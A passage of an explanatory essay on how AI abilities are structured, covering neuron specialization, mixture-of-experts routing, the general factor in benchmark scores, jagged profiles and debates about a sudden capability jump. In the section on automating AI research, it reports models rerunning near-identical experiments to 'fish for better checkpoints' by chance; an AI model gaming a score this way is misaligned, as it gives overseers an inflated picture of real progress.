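An earlier study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found much less order. It looked for neurons for mathematics and for understanding other minds in 16 models. Disabling the "mathematics" neurons often harmed the understanding of other minds more than disabling the neurons supposedly responsible for it. Jamaa and colleagues chose the neurons that responded most strongly, while Han and colleagues chose those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Han and colleagues' method suits the question better, because a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the answer.

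But an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks of the same kind still depended mostly on different neurons. Each of Han's four groups is therefore a set of loosely related skills rather than a single mechanism.

### Experts that are not specialists

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are not modules in the psychological sense, although the design looks modular. Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a small network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with several, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral, from late 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. The main purpose is to save computation, since most of the model is not used for any given token.

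Mixtral's developers found little sign that its experts had divided up subjects such as biology and philosophy. The router's choices seemed to follow grammar more than topic. Later research has found more specialization. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts with quite precise functions, including one that handles patent and legal citations, while *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated small topics.

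*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that one expert often serves several subjects, with different neurons inside it for each, so the specialization doesn't match the designers' division of the network into experts. Still, some experts matter more for particular subjects. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), three models scored about one to five points higher in mathematics when researchers increased the influence of the experts that favoured mathematics than when they reduced that influence.

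A psychological module does one kind of job, and Fodor's modules also cannot use most of what a person knows. An expert usually does many jobs, and a model uses many experts in many layers to answer a single question. An expert also has access to other information, because attention has already mixed details from the earlier text into its input. The expert for legal citations might count as a module under Barrett and Kurzban's looser definition, but we can't infer how many modules a model has from its number of experts.

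### What size and training change

Larger and more capable models seem to share more between languages but specialize more between kinds of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more between languages than a smaller model did. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which is too weak to solve their reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but had no clear division between kinds of reasoning. The two trends are compatible because a network can be more efficient by using one representation of "small" in every language and still need different computations for adding numbers and understanding an insult. GPT-2 is also much older than the other models, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

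A single design doesn't guarantee a single mechanism, because what a network learns also depends on how it is trained. Weight decay can help a network replace a memorized table with a rule, and the number of past positions in a network's input can determine whether it learns ellipses or forces.

Han's study also weakens Hanson's argument from the number of modules in the brain, because the models developed separate groups of neurons for social and physical reasoning without anyone having to invent either group.

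## Uneven abilities and the general factor in AI models

Researchers can also look for a general mechanism without looking inside a network. They give many models the same tests and check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren. By this method, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. Yet a model that solves research problems in physics may do ordinary office work badly.

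### Language models as test-takers

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 when people take varied tests, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. A mathematics score correlated most strongly with this factor, with a loading of 0.96.

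Part of this strength comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so researchers can ask it thousands of questions and get scores with very little random error. The average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the twelve came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, none measured spatial ability, and the three scores for factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

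The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of models in it. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85 per cent of them, mostly because they were close variants of others, but many of the remaining models probably still descend from the same few originals.

The result holds for newer models and a different set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

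### Did the factor weaken?

If models are becoming more specialized, the general factor should weaken over time. Krakauer looked for this weakening in models released between 2019 and 2025, using four tests that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The table gives the share of variance that the first principal component explained in each period.

| Period | Models | First component |
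|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of reasoning models, mixtures of experts and tool use. But the last figure means very little. Even if four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because the scores of so few models can easily correlate by chance. Krakauer accepts that the data are too limited to confirm a second factor.

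The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is better evidence because it rests on more models, and the periods are short enough that general progress within each one can't have affected the scores much. But the fall may have happened without any specialization, because when the best models approach full marks on a test, the differences between their scores shrink and chance accounts for a larger share of what is left. That weakens the correlations between tests.

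The correlations in the paper are also inconsistent. Krakauer gives a range of 0.42 to 0.96 for eight tests, but a chart of six partly different tests includes a correlation of only 0.04, between programming and a hard test of knowledge. How general the models look therefore depends a good deal on which tests are included. The paper also gives the number of pairs among those six tests as 28, when there are only 15.

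Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the scores on five tests. Most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he interprets as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction would produce negative correlations anyway. When all five tests contribute about equally to the component, the five remainders for each model add up to roughly zero, so some have to be high when others are low. This makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. It is more informative to look at which remainders tended to rise together. Those for competition mathematics rose with those for hard science questions, and those for school arithmetic rose with those for programming.

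### Three reasons for scores to rise together

A common factor in models could have at least three causes. Newer and larger models may be better at everything. Models may learn from much the same text, so a developer with a good collection gets a model good at many subjects. Or models may use the same internal mechanisms for different tasks. Only this third cause resembles a general core.

Correlations between test scores can't show whether AI models have one general ability or many separate skills that improve together, just as they can't settle whether Spearman's or Thomson's theory of human intelligence is right. Suppose a model's skills are completely separate, but a bigger training budget improves all of them. If the budget accounts for 75 per cent of the variance on every test, a factor analysis will find one general factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, which is what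 Haznitrama and colleagues found.

Researchers can test the first explanation by removing the effects of date and size. Krakauer subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance on five tests fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the steady improvement of models over time explains only a little of that share.

Size explains somewhat more. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters correlated with its general factor score at 0.54, and most of the benefit came below 10 billion parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as understanding dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size, which is still about as high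 as the average correlation between mental tests in people.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor mostly stands in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. In the model he prefers, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 per cent. But unlike the ordinary analysis, that model both includes size and lets scores level off near the top and bottom of each test. When Kearns left out size and kept the levelling-off, the two largest factors explained 41 and 37 per cent. The levelling-off therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

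Size is also only part of a training budget. Two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, which could partly explain the correlation of 0.48.

None of these studies controls for the content of the training data, which developers often keep secret. A better experiment would train many models of the same size on the same amount of text and vary only the share about one subject, such as mathematics. If more mathematical text improved only mathematics, the common factor would probably come from some training sets being better than others in every subject. If it also improved legal reasoning and planning, the three abilities would probably share mechanisms.

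Researchers can also disrupt part of a trained network. Han and colleagues disrupted the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for each task, which harmed similar tasks about ten times as much as different kinds of task. This is evidence against a single mechanism behind every score, but it doesn't rule one out, because a mechanism spread thinly across the network could have survived such a small disruption.

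### How one factor and a jagged profile can coexist

A model has a jagged profile when it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find no harder. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". A jagged profile is consistent with the strong general factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they differ from people.

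An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Law exam | Programming test | Loading a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Model B | 75 | 65 | 5 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 8 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 10 | 98 |

Model C is the best of the three models at everything and Model A is the worst. The gaps between them are perfectly regular, so every correlation is 1 and one factor explains all the variance. Yet all three models are far better than a typical adult at law and programming and very poor at the dishwasher task. Factor analysis can't detect this, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test. If every model scored zero on the dishwasher task, the scores would have no variance and researchers would have to leave the test out, so the worst weaknesses that models share never appear in a factor study.

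Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in real models. Besides their factor analysis, they gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests and compared the models' results with those of about ten people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box that can't contain one. People scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version, although the models had a complete record of their earlier moves and the people had to rely on memory.

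Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. The other eight showed no such pattern or tended to do better where people did worse. Even so, models with higher averages on standard benchmarks generally scored higher on the three tests overall, with a correlation of 0.86.

The two exceptions were also the strongest models in the comparison. Profiles may become more like those of humans as models improve, but two models are too few to show a trend.

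### Measuring an uneven mind

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way to measure such profiles in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision. The abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 58. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory, the score that mattered so much in Fourati's calculation.

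The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. Because each ability counts for a tenth of the total, a machine that could never remember anything new might still score 90. An employer might find that machine less useful than one that scored 80 with no serious weakness.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point about averages in *On the Measure of a Model*, arguing that researchers should look at how a model's success changes as tasks get harder. Suppose ten tasks are numbered 1 to 10 in order of increasing difficulty. One model completes the five easiest, and another completes only the odd-numbered ones. Both succeed half the time, but we can predict the first model's failures much more easily.

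Dhar and colleagues measure this by the spread of a model's successes around their average difficulty. For yes-or-no results, they add up the squared distances from that average and take the square root. The first model's successes have an average difficulty of 3 and a spread of √10, or about 3.2. The second model's successes have an average difficulty of 5 and a spread of √40, or about 6.3. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread, so the first model is twice as general as the second.

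Under this measure, a model that can do only the easiest task would count as infinitely general, because its spread is zero. The result also depends on how we rank tasks by difficulty. Loading a dishwasher is easy for people and hard for current models, so a profile that looks jagged on a scale of human difficulty might look smooth on a scale of machine difficulty.

People's abilities are uneven too. In an earlier study, people solved 81 per cent of a set of picture puzzles like Raven's matrices. In a study by Haznitrama and colleagues, people solved only about 44 per cent of similar puzzles made from letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, did better on text than on pictures.

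### Physics problems and office work

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems that experts contributed from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published calculation for a model black hole in four dimensions instead of five. A physicist who had worked on the original paper took about a day to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and get the answer.

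GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other models solved between 21 and 34. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas for the black hole without changing them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors.

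The only problem the model missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This required working backwards from imprecise data to an underlying rule, and the solution involved reading the question somewhat loosely.

All 50 problems had answers that a program could check, and most extended a known result with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to choose questions worth asking and turn them into calculations. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that models are poor at changing direction like this and tend to propose dull details when asked for new problems.

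When Chandra and colleagues wrote, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the field.

Scores were lower on another physics benchmark. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theory's conditions changed. The models completed 49 to 68 per cent of the first kind of problem and, without outside help, 19 to 74 per cent of the second. Tools helped four of the models, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of their arguments. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues marked each part of a solution, while Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answer, which a model can get right without a complete argument.

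Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

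The employee standard is much stricter than the average because failing one requirement means failing the standard, just as one wrong step meant failing a longer task in Schaeffer's account of emergent abilities. If a model meets each of ten requirements 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time.

### Why abilities are uneven

The contrast between physics and office work may come partly from how models are trained. Developers often train a reasoning model by having it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that reach the right answer. This is easy in mathematics or programming, where software can check the result. It is much harder for a research plan, which an expert has to read and which may take months to test. Other researchers, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, also see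 a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the contrast is weak evidence for it because the two kinds of task differ in other ways. The physics problems usually built on published papers. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of them without web access, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that the leading models have memorized much of the literature. Physicists write down their methods in great detail, but hardly anyone writes down how to tell which of a project's results will interest Epoch's readers. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather background information and use several tools, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

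Checkable answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to do well at a task. No simple program can judge whether a letter of condolence is good, but models write such letters fluently because they have learned from a great deal of human writing. Anyone can check whether a dishwasher is full, yet general models almost never loaded one successfully in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test. Text contains little of the detail needed to control a robot's joints, and practice with a robot is slow. The supply of examples and the speed of practice seem to matter at least as much as whether someone can check the result.

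Weak perception can also look like weak reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it searched for tokens in a grid of pictures, and 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description of the grid. The description added no new information, so GPT-5 could already reason well enough to do the task but had trouble reading the pictures. Automatic notes of earlier moves made no significant difference on this test, as we might expect when the models already had a full record.

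Other weaknesses arise because the architecture lacks a needed mechanism. For example, customers get a fixed copy of a model, so more training before release would not give it a way to store lasting memories in its network afterwards. A weakness at graphic design, by contrast, might disappear with more examples or better feedback.

Some of the unevenness also comes from how researchers measure ability. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for these benchmarks. Scores then overstate a model's practical ability in a subject. This probably doesn't explain the physics results, because the problems were unpublished, although some experts had used AI to help solve them.

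Developers' choices matter too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The differences are small and could come from the data, the training or the design, but they show that models at almost the same general level can have different strengths.

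The same is true of successive versions of one model. GPT-6.2 Astra was far better than GPT-6 Astra at controlling robots, yet both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's work. The average on Epoch's work rose from 65 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 82 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. If Epoch used the same tasks and standards both times, models can also improve quickly at work that is hard to check.

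## Whether one more insight could still cause a jump

Some weaknesses of AI models should shrink as developers add examples and feedback, but others may last until somebody invents a new mechanism. The current argument for a jump is that if they do, the first machine with that mechanism might also have all the abilities of today's models. It could recall more facts than any person, read a long book in seconds and run as thousands of copies.

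According to this argument, existing skill is an overhang, meaning that a new insight could put it to use at once. A model may contain more knowledge of law, accounting and programming than most professionals have, yet be unable to run a small business for a year because it keeps repeating earlier mistakes. If one change let it learn from them, the value of its work could rise from almost nothing to that of a whole office. The jump would be sudden only if the new mechanism worked with existing models and no simpler substitute already provided most of the benefit.

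### A learning algorithm like the brain's

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, predicts that researchers will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks this core is a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex.

As evidence that something is missing, he says that models can't carry out a very large project alone. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other species, whereas models need people to step in repeatedly. He also points out that eight billion people share one brain design, and any of them can learn to operate a new kind of robot in a few hours. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, which he says a language model trained without grammatical text would never do.

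These examples show a real gap, but they don't show that closing it requires a different algorithm. Byrnes believes that language models can never close it, but says he won't argue for that belief. He offers the cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists. He considers the cortex more or less uniform, though the experiments on rewired ferrets support that only for sensory areas. He also notes that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, but the human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, which leaves room for a great many mechanisms.

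He expects the change to be extremely sudden. A brain-like system might reach human level with about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the computation that developers used for leading language models in 2022. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, superintelligence would be at most two years and about 30 person-years of research away. Language models get much of their ability early by imitating people, but a brain-like learner would have to start from nothing, so any obstacle that could stop it above human level would probably have stopped it before it got there.

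Byrnes's machine would start with random connections, so it would inherit none of the skills of existing models. Its overhang would consist of cheap chips, human writing and about 100,000 neuroscience papers that researchers could consult if they got stuck. It would need one five-thousandth of the computation of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This saving alone equals almost five years of progress at the sixfold yearly rate, and the new system would also be much more capable.

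A long reply to Byrnes's essay argues that a weaker version would come first. Developers could combine it with language models, or train it with far more imitation than a human brain uses. It might at first need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, so it would run in large data centres and already automate much of AI research. At the sixfold rate, closing that gap would take about four years. The reply adds that researchers needed many years to get language models this far, even though the core of one would fit in a 30-page guide.

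Byrnes asked anyone who expects a smooth rise to name the obstacle that would slow it down. The obstacle given in the reply is the inefficiency of early algorithms. It is still disputed whether people, once they understood the brain in outline, would fix those inefficiencies one at a time or nearly all at once. The transformer's history suggests they would fix them one at a time, though it is only one case.

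Byrnes explained why nobody had found such a valuable algorithm yet by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found either, despite a million-dollar prize. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof has been checked by computer. Byrnes was right that a large prize can go unclaimed for a long time. But he expected language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do, which is harder to believe now that one has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

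### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a narrower candidate in his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after their initial training. When he tried using them for tasks such as editing transcripts, he found that they did passable work but didn't get better with feedback as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

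Further training can damage a released model's existing abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Models trained with SDPO specialized faster, but they still lost earlier skills and could fail badly on unfamiliar material.

Continual learning could directly use existing skills. A company might put thousands of copies of a model into different jobs and combine what they learned, so that one system learned many jobs at once. Patel therefore expected a large jump in the value of AI. But he also expected companies to release faulty early versions quickly, which would give people plenty of warning.

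An early version of the method might also need too many demonstrations to be useful. Suppose a new employee needs five or ten demonstrations of a task and a machine needs a hundred times as many. Few employers would demonstrate a task 500 or 1,000 times, so the method might look worthless until it became much more efficient. However, copies of the model can share demonstrations, so a hundred offices could provide 1,000 by giving ten each.

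Better notes may supply part of what is missing. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC series, which uses unfamiliar puzzles. The official software deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. When researchers kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with no change to the network. This supports the expectation that developers can approximate the missing ability step by step, although notes within one test are much easier to manage than a year's experience.

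Continual learning may also be missing for economic reasons. Developers release new models every few months, and a firm that had trained its own copy would have to start again with each new release. So the lack of a commercial solution doesn't show that the problem is technically very hard.

### Zero to two more breakthroughs

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs the size of the transformer away, though he didn't say what they would be. In 2011 he had guessed that about ten insights remained.

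Progress can stay gradual if no more insights are needed, but if one is still missing, somebody could find it at almost any time and add it to models that already have most of the other abilities.

Even so, an advance the size of the transformer would not be a very large discontinuity. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was 352 times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2023. At a rate of sixfold a year, a gain that large arriving all at once today would equal 3.3 years of progress, and two such gains would equal 6.5. These figures would be too low if the new mechanism did something that existing methods could not do with any amount of computing power.

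Genewein and colleagues list a paradigm change as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They attribute most past efficiency gains to many small improvements, which is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' result.

Reasoning models show how a recent large insight spread. According to one participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's guess, OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023. It released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method four months later. The same participant gave about a 10 per cent chance that a breakthrough within a single month would take AI from a much lower level to very powerful. He gave about a 40 per cent chance to a milder possibility, that an idea less than a year old will have substantially sped up progress by the time very powerful AI arrives.

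Copying would reduce the inventor's lead but not necessarily the jump in AI as a whole. If the idea is simple, rivals can adopt it quickly, and many systems might improve suddenly within a few months of one another.

### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to the argument that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if T years have passed since the last great advance, the chance of waiting at least t more years is T/(T + t). The chance of waiting at least another T years is therefore one half, and the chance of waiting at least T/3 more years is three quarters.

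The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as deep learning within a little over five years. He thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

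The answer depends little on Lindy's law and much more on how many advances are needed. If advances like the transformer came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within three years would be 28 per cent, but the chance of at least two would be under 5 per cent.

Alexander doesn't expect a jump either. He thinks the leading companies will stay with language models as long as extra computing power keeps improving them. If that stops, he expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress then to continue from the same level at roughly the same rate.

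He says that companies already have the computers to scale up a new method, so they wouldn't have to spend years on it as they did with the transformer. But this makes his forecast of smooth progress less certain, because several years' worth of improvement might then arrive in a single training run. The forecast is most plausible if companies adopt the new method when it is only slightly better than the old one.

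In the comments, one reader argued that language models can't extend knowledge in a truly new direction, which even a good joke requires. Another, who was writing a novel, replied that he had explained his invented society's theory of souls to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and it pointed out that by this theory the heroine was not her parents' child. He had already thought of this but had not told Copilot. One anecdote proves little, but sceptics have often said that language models could never do something that the models then did a year or two later. Anyone who proposes a missing mechanism should therefore also say how to measure its absence.

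### Can AI systems find the insight themselves?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently found. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model only a single score for each attempt, while SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to give it much more detailed guidance (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

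Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours but not the internet. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, or 15 per cent after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training but fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as thinking of one.

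This comparison is harsh because Epoch chose a published success as its standard, which most human projects with the same budget would also fail to match. But other tests support the same conclusion. In research runs by the AI company Prime Intellect, the best results all came from ingredients similar to published ones. MINT also describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents wrote papers on human researchers' unpublished questions and those researchers rejected the papers.

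By contrast, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. If that is right, a person may be more likely than an AI to find the next great insight, but AI agents could shorten the period in which it works poorly and is expensive. They would also help rivals copy it faster.

These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

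### A jump in ability without a jump in effects

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there and how much it will change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow.

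Their position allows for a new insight that causes a large jump in test scores. A hospital that got a much better diagnostic model overnight would still have to test it, retrain staff and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. AI's diagnostic ability might make ten years' worth of progress in a month while patients' treatment improved at an ordinary pace.

Byrnes would reply that the brain-like AI he describes could work out how to do each new job, so nobody would need to adapt it. Continual learning would remove some of this work too, because a firm could teach a model its procedures instead of rebuilding them around a fixed tool. Neither would change the law or make patients trust a machine. The argument that organizations change slowly is weakest for AI companies, which can change their research methods quickly and have a strong incentive to.

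### What would count against each view

The table gives an observation that people could make by about 2030 and that would count against each position.

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Byrnes: language models lack the core of intelligence | Language models found and run large companies without help, or a brain-like method becomes widely used and is still below human level two years later |
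| Patel: models need to learn on the job | Models with fixed networks and good notes match experienced employees through a year of varied work |
| Yudkowsky: at most two large breakthroughs remain | Two advances as important as the transformer come into general use, and AI is still far from superintelligence |
| Gradual approximation: weaker versions come first | A new method brings several years' progress on broad measures within a few months, with no useful predecessor |
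| Alexander: a new method continues the old trend | More computing power stops improving language models, and companies find no replacement for two years |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: people and organizations set the pace | AI takes over most of the work in several regulated industries within a year of a large gain in ability |

Byrnes's view is the hardest to check in advance because he expects the new algorithm to remain obscure until shortly before superintelligence. His claim about the limits of language models is easier to test, since researchers can see whether the models learn to manage large projects alone. To notice a sudden gain from a new method, researchers also need tests that the best models can't already pass. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so a real jump could be hard to distinguish from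 a change in the tests.
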